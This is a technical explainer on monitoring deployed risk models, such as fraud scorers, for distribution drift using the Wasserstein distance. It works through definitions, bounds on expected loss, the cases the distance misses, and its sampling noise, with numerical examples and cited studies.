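# Using Wasserstein distance to detect drift and recalibrate deployed risk models

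## What is drift, and what does the Wasserstein distance measure?

A learned risk model is trained on past cases and gives each new case a risk score between 0 and 1, which users read as the probability of a bad outcome. Lenders, hospitals and payment companies use such models. The training cases come from one period, but the model goes on scoring new cases long afterwards. Drift is a change over time in the distribution of cases, the distribution of outcomes, or the relation between them. The Wasserstein distance (W1) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one into the other. An operator can compute it between old and recent cases and treat a large value as an alarm. The operator can then recalibrate, which corrects the scores with little work and without changing the model.

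### A model that scores requests

For example, an online service might receive customer requests to make a payment, change an address or raise a limit, some of which are fraudulent. A learned risk model scores every request, and the service passes those with low scores and sends the rest to a human reviewer. X denotes the model's inputs for a request, Y the outcome (1 for fraud, 0 otherwise) and s(X) the risk score.

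The model's expected loss is its average error over a distribution of requests. With squared error, the expected loss under a distribution P is the average of (s(X) − Y)² over P, so a request that scores 0.3 contributes 0.49 if it is fraudulent (Y = 1) and 0.09 if it is legitimate (Y = 0). Many papers call the expected loss "risk", which is easy to confuse with the score. The same model can have a low expected loss on last year's requests and a high one on this year's.

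Risk scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so about 200 of 1,000 requests that score 0.2 should be fraudulent. Few requests share exactly the same score, so analysts usually divide the range into bins and check each bin, as *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, 2023) points out. Calibration is separate from ranking. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged but makes every probability wrong, while a model that gives each request the overall fraud rate is calibrated but can't distinguish risky requests from safe ones. Recalibration refits the map from score to probability without retraining the model, so it can correct the halved scores but can't make the second model rank requests. Errors like the halving are easy to miss in a summary of ranking quality, but they still do harm. In lending,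 they may affect prices and approval thresholds, as *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) notes.

### Types of drift

The joint distribution of requests X and outcomes Y factors in two ways, P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y). The usual types of drift differ in which factor changes. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, from the documentation of a model-monitoring library, describes three types.

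- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. The service opens in a new country and large payments become more common, but a large payment is fraudulent as often as before.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. Fraudulent requests become twice as frequent and look just like the old ones.
- Concept drift: P(Y|X) changes. Fraudsters learn the habits of honest customers, and a kind of request that used to be safe no longer is.

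The types of drift overlap, since a change in how common an outcome is can also change its probability given the same evidence. Seldon gives an example from medicine: during an outbreak of pneumonia, a cough becomes stronger evidence of the disease, although the disease produces the same symptoms as before. The same applies to fraud. Suppose that 10% of requests are fraudulent and that a certain pattern is three times as common among fraudulent requests as among honest ones. The odds of fraud, given the pattern, are 3 to 9, a probability of 0.25. If the share of fraud doubles to 20%, the odds become 3 to 4 and the right probability is 0.43. A model that still outputs 0.25 is no longer calibrated, even though the pattern is still three times as common among fraudulent requests. Covariate shift is milder because the right probability for each request doesn't change. A model that was right for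 every kind of request remains right, but one that was right only on average over the training mix may not.

Usage of the term varies. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, use "concept drift" for any change in the distribution that generates the data, and reserve "real drift" for a change in outcomes given inputs. They also classify drift by how it unfolds over time. It can be abrupt, move smoothly from one distribution to the next, mix old and new cases in changing proportions, or be seasonal, with an old distribution returning.

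If fraud labels arrived immediately, the service could track expected loss directly and would have little need for a distance. They usually arrive late or never, so the service monitors the inputs or the scores instead. But if fraudsters imitate honest customers perfectly, neither the inputs nor the scores change, and any distance between old and new scores stays near zero even though the model fails.

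### The monitoring loop

For the service, monitoring with W1 comes down to a cycle of six steps.

1. Store a reference sample: the risk scores of training or validation cases, from a period in which the operator had checked the model against outcomes.
2. Collect a deployment window, for instance the scores of the past week.
3. Compute W1 between the reference sample and the window.
4. Compare the result with a trigger threshold. Below it, do nothing.
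5. Above it, recalibrate, using recent requests whose outcomes have come in.
6. Choose the reference sample for the next round.

Validation cases make a better reference sample than training cases. Seldon warns that a detector becomes too sensitive if its preprocessing has overfitted the reference data, and a risk model is a preprocessing step when its scores feed the detector.

The choice of reference window affects which changes are detected. Hinder and colleagues distinguish windows that stay fixed, grow, or slide forward with the data. Suppose every score rises by 0.01 a week. The distance from a fixed reference reaches 0.10 after ten weeks, but the distance from a reference that slides forward each week stays at 0.01 and never crosses a threshold of 0.05. However, even after the operator has dealt with a lasting change, a fixed reference keeps triggering alarms until somebody replaces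 it.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, ran a loop of this kind on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018, with one window a year from 2010. Their drift signal averaged the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so the study is evidence about the loop, not about W1. They set two drift thresholds. The policy left the model alone below the lower threshold and recalibrated between the two if calibration error had also passed a limit. It retrained above the upper threshold, and also recalibrated if calibration or ranking had deteriorated. Counting a retraining as five times the cost of a recalibration, they report that one policy cut retraining-related cost by about 73% compared with retraining every year. Performance was steadier from year to year, with a modest loss in ranking quality. However,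 they took the candidate thresholds from the drift values of the same nine windows on which they scored the policies, so a lender choosing thresholds in advance should expect smaller gains.

### The distance as a cost of moving mass

Picture each distribution as a pile of earth of total weight 1. A transport plan fixes how much earth goes from each place x in the first pile to each place y in the second. Formally it is a joint distribution γ whose two marginals are P and Q. W1 is the average distance travelled under the cheapest plan:

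$$W_1(P,Q) = \min_{\gamma \in \Gamma(P,Q)} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,|x-y|$$

where Γ(P,Q) is the set of all such plans. Computer scientists often call it the earth mover's distance. For data with many features, a distance between points replaces |x − y|, and finding the cheapest plan means solving a large linear program. Risk scores lie on a line, and there the problem has a shortcut: sort both samples, pair the smallest with the smallest and so on upwards, and average the gaps. For two samples of n scores each,

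$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_{(i)} - y_{(i)}|$$

where x₍ᵢ₎ and y₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest scores. The reason, which Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, give in their proof, is that crossing routes never help. If a plan sends the lower of two scores to the higher destination and the higher score to the lower one, swapping the destinations cannot lengthen the total journey. Undo every crossing and the sorted pairing remains.

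Suppose the stored reference scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and the scores in the deployment window are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Paired in order, they differ by 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. These gaps add up to 0.5, so the mean gap, W1, is 0.10. Pairing the reference score 0.1 with 0.7 and the reference score 0.7 with 0.1, with the other pairs unchanged, would give a larger mean gap of 0.34.

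The two samples need not be the same size. In the general case W1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions F and G, the curves that give the share of scores at or below each value:

$$W_1(P,Q) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |F(t)-G(t)|\,dt$$

*Surrogate-Assisted Framework for SI-Compliant Interconnect Design Optimization Using the Earth Mover's Distance* (2026) credits the proof to Vallender (1974). In the example, the curves differ by 0.4 between 0.2 and 0.4, by 0.2 between 0.4 and 0.5, and nowhere else, so the area between them is again 0.10.

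Becker and colleagues prove that this area, W1, divided by the length of the score range, equals the average change in the share of cases above a cut-off, taken over all possible cut-offs. They compare the scores of two groups of people, while a drift monitor compares two periods. In this example the range has length 1, so the share of requests going to review changes by 10 percentage points on average. The change depends on the cut-off, with the share doubling from 40% to 80% at 0.25 and staying the same at 0.6.

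W1 is never smaller than the gap between the two means. In the example, the mean score rises from 0.30 to 0.40, and W1 equals that gap of 0.10 because no score falls. If all the scores started at 0.5, and half fell to 0.3 while the other half rose to 0.7, the mean would stay at 0.5 but W1 would be 0.2.

In real samples, part of any measured distance is due to chance. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a multidimensional version of the distance with a fixed threshold of 0.05 gave false alarms in 50% to 100% of comparisons where there was no shift.

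### The dual form

W1 has a second definition that mentions no transport at all. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of distance between its inputs. Take every function f whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, compute its average under each distribution, and look for the largest difference:

$$W_1(P,Q) = \sup_{\|f\|_L \le 1} \big( \mathbb{E}_P[f] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f] \big)$$

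When a plan moves mass from x to y, the value of f changes by at most |x − y|, so under any plan the average of f changes by at most the average distance moved. This proves one half of the equality. The other half is the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, which guarantees that we can choose f to bring this change as close as we like to the smallest average distance over all plans. In the running example, with P as the deployment scores, f(x) = x reaches that smallest distance, because the average of f is the mean score and the means differ by 0.10.

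The dual form connects the distance to the model's quality. If the model's loss, suitably scaled, is one of the functions in the dual form, then W1 limits how much the expected loss can have changed.

### Other distances

Several other measures have the same form but use a different set of functions, as *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) explains. Step functions, which jump from 1 to 0 at some cut-off, give the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest vertical gap between F and G. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a set of smooth functions determined by a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two points. Other measures compare the two distributions' probabilities, p and q, at each value or in each bin. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence sums p log(p/q) over all values. The population stability index (PSI), common in credit scoring, sorts scores into bins and sums (p − q)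 log(p/q) over them.

The table below applies each definition to the running example and to three cases in which every score moves from 0.1 to a single new value. PSI uses two bins, split at 0.25, and MMD uses a Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/0.2²), where d is the distance between two scores.

| Measure | Running example | All from 0.1 to 0.2 | All from 0.1 to 0.5 | All from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
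| W1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| KS | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KL | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| PSI | 0.72 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| MMD | 0.48 | 0.67 | 1.40 | 1.41 |

Only W1 keeps growing in proportion to the size of the shift. The KS statistic reaches its maximum once the two sets of scores no longer overlap, however small the gap between them. *Void-and-Cluster Sampling of Large Scattered Data and Trajectories* (2019) chose W1 over KS because KS is not robust to small shifts in value. KL is infinite whenever one sample has mass where the other has none, which is nearly always the case with raw scores. MMD levels off once the shift is much larger than the kernel width.

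PSI depends on the bins. In the running example, PSI would be 0 if the split were at 0.6 instead of 0.25. PSI also depends on how cases are pooled. *REDNET-ML* (2026), a project that scores the risk of harmful algal blooms at plants on the Omani coast, compared scores from 2025 with those from earlier years. PSI ranged from 1.4 to 5.2 at individual plants but could be as low as about 0.79 when the plants were taken together.

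W1 also has drawbacks. When there is no drift, the KS statistic has the same sampling distribution for every continuous distribution of scores, so one table of critical values is enough. Ramdas and colleagues explain that the sampling distribution of W1 instead depends on the unknown distribution of the scores. They add that the error in estimating W1 grows with the number of features in a way that the error in estimating MMD does not.

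W1 has the same units as the data, which makes a value of 0.10 on a probability scale easy to interpret, but changing the scale changes the result. If all scores rise from 0.001 to 0.01, a tenfold increase in risk, W1 is only 0.009. On the log-odds scale, which many models use internally, the same change gives a W1 of 2.3, while a change from 0.50 to 0.51 gives 0.04. Becker and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing scores with ranks before computing the distance, but the result is then no longer in units of probability. A service concerned with rare frauds has to choose a scale before setting the threshold.

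## What does the distance say about a model's errors?

If a model stays fixed while its cases drift, the dual form shows that its expected loss can change by at most L times W1, where L is a Lipschitz constant. This bound depends on conditions that are hard to check in practice. It also covers only average loss, so decisions, rare events and calibration need separate analysis.

### The bound on expected loss

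Let g(z) be the model's loss on a case z, and suppose that g has a Lipschitz constant of L. Then g/L has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and belongs to the set of functions in the dual form, so its averages under P and Q differ by at most W1. Multiplying by L gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[g]-\mathbb{E}_P[g]\big| \le L\,W_1(P,Q)$$

With L = 2 and W1 = 0.10, the expected loss can rise or fall by at most 0.20, and it may not change at all. If L is known, a small distance limits how much worse the model can have become, but a large distance doesn't prove that it has got worse.

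The bound's requirements depend on how a case is defined. For the fraud service, a case could be a risk score together with its outcome, (s, Y), with |s − s′| + |Y − Y′| as the distance between two cases. Squared error then has L = 2, because it changes by at most 2 per unit of score and by at most 1 when the outcome flips. With this definition, the bound holds for every type of drift. However, computing the distance requires recent outcomes, and a service that has them can average the loss directly.

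Without outcomes, the distance covers only the inputs, and g(x) has to be the average loss over the outcomes that occur at input x. This average must be the same function in both periods, as it is under covariate shift, and it must be Lipschitz. It is easy to choose too small an L, because L has to cover the variation of outcome probabilities as well as the variation of the model's scores, and only the latter can be determined from the model. Suppose a model gives every request a score of 0.2, so that its squared error is 0.04 on a legitimate request and 0.64 on a fraudulent one. If the probability of fraud equals x, an input between 0 and 1, the average loss is 0.04 + 0.6x, so L is 0.6, although the constant score would suggest 0. If every request then moves from x = 0.1 to x = 0.5, the average loss rises from 0.10 to 0.34, and this rise of 0.24 is exactly 0.6 × 0.4.

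The same reasoning applies when the service monitors scores. If the model is calibrated in both periods, its average squared error at score s is s(1 − s), whose slope is never steeper than 1, so the expected loss changes by at most W1. In the example with five scores in each sample and a W1 of 0.10, the expected loss would rise from 0.166 to 0.200, about a third of the maximum change. However, this bound assumes that the model is still calibrated, which is what the operator wants to check.

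### TRACE: estimating the bound from data

Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a diagnostic around this bound. They consider a team that replaces an old model with one trained on newer data and wants to know how far the expected loss on the old distribution will change. For example, a hospital might update an imaging model with data from another hospital's scanners and need it to keep working on its own patients. The change is at most the sum of four terms:

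- the old model's generalization gap, which is the difference between its training loss and its expected loss on the old distribution;
- the new model's generalization gap, measured on the new distribution;
- the difference between the two models' training losses;
- the covariate shift penalty, which is the difference between the new model's expected losses on the new and old distributions.

The terms cover the steps from the old model's expected loss on the old distribution to its training loss, then to the new model's training loss, the new model's expected loss on the new distribution, and finally the new model's expected loss on the old distribution. The total change can't exceed the sum of the steps' sizes. L times W1 limits the covariate shift penalty. Apart from an allowance for random variation in the labels, it also limits the part of the difference in training losses that comes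 from giving the old model new data. The average distance between the two models' outputs limits the rest of that difference.

The proof assumes that the loss is Lipschitz in the input for each fixed outcome, and infers that the average loss has the same Lipschitz constant. The model that always scores 0.2 is a counterexample. The inference also requires an assumption about how fast outcome probabilities vary with the input.

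To estimate L, Anjidani and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input on held-out cases and take the 0.99 quantile of its size. The gradient can exceed this estimate. If its size is 1 for 99.5% of held-out cases and 50 for the rest, the estimate is 1, and drift may then move many more cases into the region where it is 50. The formal guarantee applies only if the estimate is at least as large as the true L. No observed gradient can exceed the true L, so this happens only if the largest 1% of gradients all equal it.

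The distance is also an approximation. Distances between raw pixels mean little, so the researchers used a pretrained network, ResNet-50, to turn each image into 2,048 numbers and compared those. They then used squared distances to compute a debiased Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed transport cost that is faster to calculate. If every image moves half as far, W1 halves but a squared cost falls to about a quarter, so the divergence can't directly replace W1 in the inequality.

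Despite these gaps, a score built from the terms might still rank changes correctly. On two artificial datasets, the score's Spearman rank correlation with the measured change in loss was 0.984 for Gaussian clusters and 0.818 for interleaved crescents, where 1 means identical order. But the bound was very loose. For the strongest shift reported on the crescents, it was 21.54 when the true change in loss was 0.33. In one run on the clusters, the distance term contributed 0.0047 to a bound of 32.72, and nearly all the rest came from the difference between the models' outputs.

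Results on DomainNet, a collection of images in different styles, are less favourable to the distance. Anjidani and colleagues took a model trained on photographs and fine-tuned it on paintings, adding 50 at a time and choosing those closest to the photographs. Between the first and second rounds, the distance fell from 0.0182 to 0.0051, but the change in error on photographs grew from 5.82 to 8.71 percentage points. The difference between the models' outputs also grew in that round, but it was largest, at 66.56, in a run that chose paintings by MMD, where error changed by only 4.48 points.

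Their best result comes from a test with 20 candidate models fine-tuned on sketches. The score had a rank correlation of 0.944 with the measured change in loss, and it perfectly separated harmful updates from harmless ones when "harmful" meant a rise in loss of more than 0.13. But the distance was almost the same for all 20 candidates, so the score varied almost entirely with the difference in outputs. The test therefore supports comparing models' outputs but provides little evidence about W1. A baseline that used only the model's confidence separated the updates nearly as well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.980 against 1.000.

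For small shifts, the bound and the true change in loss grow at different rates in Anjidani and colleagues' linear regression example, although they also argue from it that the rates are the same. In their own formulas, the difference between the two models' weights is proportional to the square of the shift, so the change in loss is too. If the shift becomes ten times smaller, the bound shrinks tenfold and the true change a hundredfold.

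### The direction of drift

The bound L times W1 is the same whichever direction the inputs move. Suppose a score rises by 2 per unit of one feature and by 0.01 per unit of another. If either feature increases by 0.1 in every request, W1 is 0.1 and the bound on the change in the average score is about 0.2. The average score actually rises by 0.2 if the first feature moves and by 0.001 if the second does.

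Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, derives a bound that takes direction into account. The inputs of a fixed model follow a path X_t over a period of length T, with velocity Ẋ_t. The Jacobian J is the gradient of the score with respect to the inputs, so JẊ_t is the speed at which the score changes. If r(t) is the expected loss at time t, its variance over the period satisfies

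$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \le \frac{\beta^2 T}{\pi^2}\int_0^T \mathbb{E}\,\|J(X_t)\dot X_t\|^2\,dt$$

where β limits how fast the loss changes relative to the score. The proof has two steps. A quantity can vary over a period only if it has a nonzero rate of change, and a standard inequality limits its variance by the integral of that rate squared, times T/π². The assumption about β then limits the rate for the loss by the speed of the score. Because the bound concerns variance, it gives no warning of a loss that is high throughout.

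Landers tested the role of direction using data from chemical sensors that drifted over three years. The classifier used 128 inputs to distinguish five gases. Landers estimated four directions of drift from the early data and trained the classifier so that its output changed little along them. On later batches, this reduced cross-entropy loss from 2.151 to 1.244 and raised accuracy from 57.6% to 68.0%. The same training with four random directions reduced the loss only to 2.117. All these models received the same inputs, so no distance between inputs could have predicted which models would fail.

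However, the assumption about β can fail under pure covariate shift for the same reason as the inference in *TRACE*. When inputs move to where outcomes have different probabilities, the loss changes even if the score doesn't. Landers adds a remainder term for this and tests it in a simulation where the probability of the outcome rises with the input at a rate c. Flattening the model cut the variance of the loss from 0.0092 to almost nothing with c = 0, but with c = 2 the variance was 0.0055 although the score hardly moved. In all 400 runs with c above 0, the bound failed without the remainder and held with it. An operator without labels can't evaluate the remainder, because that requires knowing how outcome probabilities vary with the input.

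Landers computes a monitoring signal by multiplying the squared speed at which the average input moves by the model's sensitivity in the direction of movement. On air-quality data, this product had a rank correlation of 0.044 with the next period's squared change in loss, compared with 0.169 for drift speed alone. Averaging the product over three periods raised its correlation to 0.353. Landers reports no corresponding average for drift speed alone, so the smoothing may account for some of the gain.

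### Yes-or-no decisions

The service's decision to send a request to a reviewer is a step function of the score. It jumps at the cut-off, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. If the cut-off is 0.25 and every score rises from 0.249 to 0.251, W1 is only 0.002, but the share of requests under review goes from 0% to 100%.

Detectors with fixed cut-offs face the same problem. *Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) flags a text as machine-written when its score exceeds a cut-off set on human-written texts. The paper's theorem implies that, with 10,000 such texts and 95% confidence, the false-positive rate lies within 1.4 percentage points of its target, provided new human texts come from the same distribution as the old ones. A small W1 between old and new scores can't replace that assumption without a limit on how many scores lie close to the cut-off.

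A limit on density is enough. Let C be the highest density of the reference scores, so that an interval of width w contains at most a share Cw of them. With F and G again as the two cumulative distribution functions,

$$\sup_t |F(t)-G(t)| \le \sqrt{2\,C\,W_1}$$

To see why, suppose the curves differ by k at some cut-off. Cumulative curves never fall, and the reference curve rises by at most C per unit of score, so on one side of the cut-off the gap shrinks by at most C per unit. W1 is the area between the curves, so it is at least the area of a triangle with height k and base k/C, which is k²/(2C).

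With a density bound of 2 and W1 = 0.01, the gap can be as large as 0.20. The share of requests under review could therefore change by 20 percentage points at the worst cut-off, even though the average change over all cut-offs is 1 point. Fraud scores usually cluster near zero, which weakens the bound further. If half of all requests score below 0.01, the density bound C is at least 50, and the formula gives a limit of 1 or more for the same W1. That limit is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 1.

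*Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies the inequality to conformal prediction, which gives each prediction a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The width of the range comes from a quantile of past errors. If the errors drift, the actual probability differs from the chosen one by the gap between the old and new cumulative curves at that quantile, so the density bound limits the difference. Here W1 compares distributions of errors, so an operator can compute it only once the true values are known.

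### Quantiles

An operator may also set a cut-off at a quantile, for example to review the riskiest 5% of requests. W1 has a simple form in terms of quantiles, which *Beyond recency and magnitude* (2026), a paper on safety stocks, uses to measure the influence of a single past error:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\int_0^1 |F^{-1}(u)-G^{-1}(u)|\,du$$

where F⁻¹(u) is the score below which a share u of cases lies. This is the sorted pairing again, with the gaps averaged over all ranks. W1 therefore equals the average movement of the quantiles, but an individual quantile can move much further. Suppose that 940 of 1,000 requests score 0.1 and 60 score 0.3, so that the 95th percentile is 0.3. If 20 of the 60 fall to 0.1, the 95th percentile drops to 0.1. It has moved by 0.2 while W1 is 0.004. Quantiles are unstable where scores are sparse, whereas the share above a fixed cut-off is unstable where scores are dense.

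Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, derive a guarantee of this average kind for a fraud detector. The detector scores each account by how well its features fit those of its neighbours in a network, and flags scores beyond the 95th percentile of legitimate accounts. Moving an account's inputs by a distance d changes its score by at most Ld, for a constant L, so any plan for moving the inputs also gives a plan for moving the scores at most L times as far. If the inputs drift by at most δ in W1 at each step, the score quantiles therefore move by at most Ltδ on average after t steps. Bayram and Cordy note that this bound does not control the 95th percentile itself, so they measured it.

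After 20 steps of simulated drift, the 95th percentile of legitimate scores had shifted by 42.7 on Ethereum accounts and 3.4 on Reddit accounts. For scale, the median legitimate Ethereum account has a score of about 1,000 in absolute value. The false-positive rate was 6.1% on Ethereum and 7.1% on Reddit, against a target of 5%. The detector held up reasonably well, but the theoretical bound was too loose to predict this. The bound on the shift in the average score was 526 times the observed shift on Ethereum and 4,540 times on Reddit. It was so loose because L allows for every feature to move in the most damaging direction, while in the simulation an account's features and those of its neighbours moved together. Almost any drift would exceed an alarm threshold based on such a bound.

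### Drift that the distance misses or exaggerates

**The relation between inputs and outcomes reverses.** Suppose half of all payments are large and half are small. The model scores large ones 0.9 and small ones 0.1, which match the true fraud rates. Fraudsters then switch to small payments, and the two rates swap while the mix of payments stays the same. W1 is zero for both inputs and scores, yet the expected squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.73. A distance over scores and outcomes together does detect the change, and is 0.64 with the distance between pairs defined above.

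Xu and colleagues bound the distance between a model's old and new errors using one term for each source of drift. The first term is proportional to W1 between the old and new inputs. The second is proportional to W1 between the outcomes that the old and new relations would produce on the new inputs. If the relation changes but the inputs do not, only the second term can be positive. Estimating the second term requires outcomes, which in their experiments came from several training sources whose mixture stood in for the unknown future data. Training a model to reduce this term, and reweighting past cases to account for the change in inputs, brought the gap between intended and actual coverage down to 3.2%. The prediction sets were on average 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method.

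**Inputs move along a direction that the model ignores.** If the service records account numbers and starts issuing higher ones, W1 between inputs can be very large while every score stays the same. Monitoring scores avoids this false alarm. But a feature that the model ignores may still affect outcomes. If the model ignores account age, and new accounts are more often fraudulent, an influx of new accounts raises the fraud rate without necessarily changing the scores.

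**Two distributions can be a small distance apart and still differ greatly in the tail.** In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) study forecasts of an AI system's worst failures in deployment, based on a much smaller evaluation set. They compare the score that one case in n exceeds under each of two distributions. However small W1 and the KL divergence are, these two scores can differ by any amount if n is large enough.

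W1 can stay small when the tail of the score distribution changes sharply. Suppose the reference scores have no upper limit and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. In the new period, one case in 1,000 comes instead from an exponential distribution with mean 10. No quantile falls, so W1 equals the difference in means, 0.001 × 9 = 0.009. Yet the score that one case in a million exceeds rises from 13.8 to 69, and the score that one in a billion exceeds rises from 20.7 to 138. Probabilities can't move that far because they lie between 0 and 1, but their tails can change just as sharply in relative terms. If the share of requests that score above 0.9 rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a reviewer who handles only those requests gets a hundred times as many, but W1 can be below 0.001.

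*Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (2026) proves a related result for sums of several risks, such as an insurer's total claims. Suppose the insurer knows how its risks depend on one another to within some Wasserstein distance. Far enough out in the tail, the worst case is as bad as it would be without this knowledge, however small the distance.

### Calibration when the mix of cases changes

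A model can also lose its calibration when its scores don't change. Suppose two groups of requests, A and B, both score 0.3, but the true fraud rate is 0.1 in group A and 0.5 in group B. When the groups are the same size, the overall fraud rate is 0.3, so the model is calibrated. If group A disappears, the true rate rises to 0.5, but every request still scores 0.3, so W1 between the old and new scores is zero. More generally, if B makes up a share b of requests, the true rate is 0.1 + 0.4b, which equals the score only when b is 0.5.

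Nothing has changed within either group, so if the service records which group a request belongs to, this is covariate shift and a monitor on the inputs can detect it. If the distance between A and B is 1, half of the mass has moved by 1 and W1 is 0.5. The average squared error is 0.13 in group A and 0.29 in group B, so L is 0.16 and the bound is 0.08. The expected loss rises by exactly 0.08, from 0.21 to 0.29. An estimate of L from the model's gradients would be 0 rather than 0.16, because both groups have the same score and therefore the same loss for each outcome.

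If the service doesn't record the group, and the groups look alike in everything it does record, the same event is concept drift in the service's data. No distance computed without the outcomes can detect it.

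## How accurately can the distance be estimated from samples?

The service has only samples from P and Q, and two samples differ by chance even when nothing has drifted. For risk scores, a short formula gives the size of this noise floor, which is small with a few thousand cases. With many features, the noise floor falls so slowly as the samples grow that operators often replace W1 with a quantity that is easier to estimate, though each such replacement misses some kinds of drift.

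### The noise floor for risk scores

Suppose half of all requests score 0.1 and half score 0.9. A reference sample of 100 requests might contain 47 with the high score, and a deployment window of 100 might contain 54. Then 7% of the mass must move by 0.8, so W1 is 0.056 even though there was no drift. If scores can take any value between 0 and 1, W1 is practically never zero, because the two samples' sorted scores would have to match exactly.

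The average size of this effect follows from the area between the cumulative curves. In a sample of n cases, the share of scores at or below t varies around its true value F(t) with a standard deviation of √(F(t)(1 − F(t))/n). For the difference between two independent samples of n and m cases, 1/n + 1/m replaces 1/n. The difference is approximately normal, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Adding up over all t gives

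$$\mathbb{E}[W_1] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \sqrt{F(t)(1-F(t))}\,dt$$

*Distributional Limit Theory for Optimal Transport*, a review by del Barrio, González-Sanz and colleagues (2025), includes the limit theorem behind this approximation. The theorem requires the integral to be finite, which is always true for scores between 0 and 1. The table applies the formula to three score distributions, with the same number of cases in both samples.

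| Cases in each sample | Uniform on [0, 1] | Exponential with mean 0.05 | Half 0, half 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.063 | 0.013 | 0.080 |
| 200 | 0.031 | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| 20,000 | 0.003 | 0.0006 | 0.004 |

The last column gives the worst case on a probability scale, because √(F(1 − F)) can't exceed 1/2. Scores that cluster near zero, as fraud scores often do, have a much lower noise floor, but a given percentage change in them also produces a smaller W1.

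In the earlier example with five scores in each sample, W1 was 0.10. If F is the distribution of the five reference scores, the formula gives a noise floor of about 0.13, so a W1 of 0.10 is no evidence of drift.

With 200 uniform scores in each sample, W1 averages 0.031 with a standard deviation of about 0.014, so a reading of 0.05 isn't unusual even without drift. If the window stays at 200 cases, even an unlimited reference sample lowers that average only to 0.022.

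Subtracting the noise floor from every reading would make some readings too low. Chance differences inflate W1 mainly where the two true curves coincide, because any gap there adds to the distance. Where the curves are well apart, chance widens the gap about as often as it narrows it. Del Barrio and colleagues give conditions under which this upward bias becomes negligible compared with 1/√n. For example, if the reference scores are uniform between 0 and 0.9 and the new scores are uniform between 0.1 and 1, the true W1 is 0.10. With 200 cases in each sample, the average reading is also about 0.10, so subtracting a noise floor of about 0.03 would underestimate the distance.

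The formula assumes that cases are independent. If the requests in both samples come in groups of ten with identical scores, 200 requests carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the noise floor for uniform scores rises from 0.031 to 0.099. *An empirical central limit theorem in L^1 for stationary sequences* (2008) proves a limit theorem for W1 that covers many kinds of dependent data, but to use it an operator would have to estimate how strongly the cases depend on each other.

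### Why many features need so much data

Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, prove upper limits on the average W1 between a sample of n cases and the distribution it came from. If the tails of the distribution aren't too heavy, the average is at most a constant times

- n^(−1/2) for one feature,
- n^(−1/2) log(1 + n) for two features,
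- n^(−1/d) for d features, if d is more than 2.

The same rates apply to the distance between two samples of equal size from the same source, because that distance is on average between one and two times the distance from one sample to the source. Halving the error requires four times as much data with one feature and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much with ten.

The reason is that a sample can't fill a space with many dimensions. Halving every side of a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 produces 1,024 smaller cubes with sides of 0.5. A sample of 1,024 cases from the uniform distribution on the original cube leaves about 37% of the smaller cubes empty, and the mass in an empty cube has to move to cases elsewhere, typically over a distance comparable to the side length. Halving that length again produces 1,024 times as many cubes, so it takes about 1,024 times as many cases to leave the same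 share empty. Fournier and Guillin use an argument of this kind to show that no better rate is possible for the uniform distribution.

The constants are also large. *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) calculates them for data inside a ball of diameter 1, where W1 cannot exceed 1. With ten features and straight-line distance, the upper limit is 5.73/n^(1/10), which falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 38 million. The actual noise may be much smaller, since the limit for one feature, 2.42/√n, is nearly eight times the true average for uniform scores. The limits therefore don't rule out using W1 with ten features, but they are too loose to help choose a trigger threshold.

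With many features, the noise floor is high but stable. Del Barrio and colleagues show that the variance of W1 between a sample of n points and a fixed distribution is at most σ²/n for any number of features, where σ² is the total variance of the features. An operator could therefore measure the usual distance during periods without drift and look for departures from it.

A small drift may barely change the estimated distance. Suppose that chance leaves a gap of 0.5 between a case and the one it is matched with in the other sample. If drift then moves the case by 0.05 at right angles to the gap, the gap grows only to 0.502. In high-dimensional data, most gaps are nearly at right angles to any given direction of drift.

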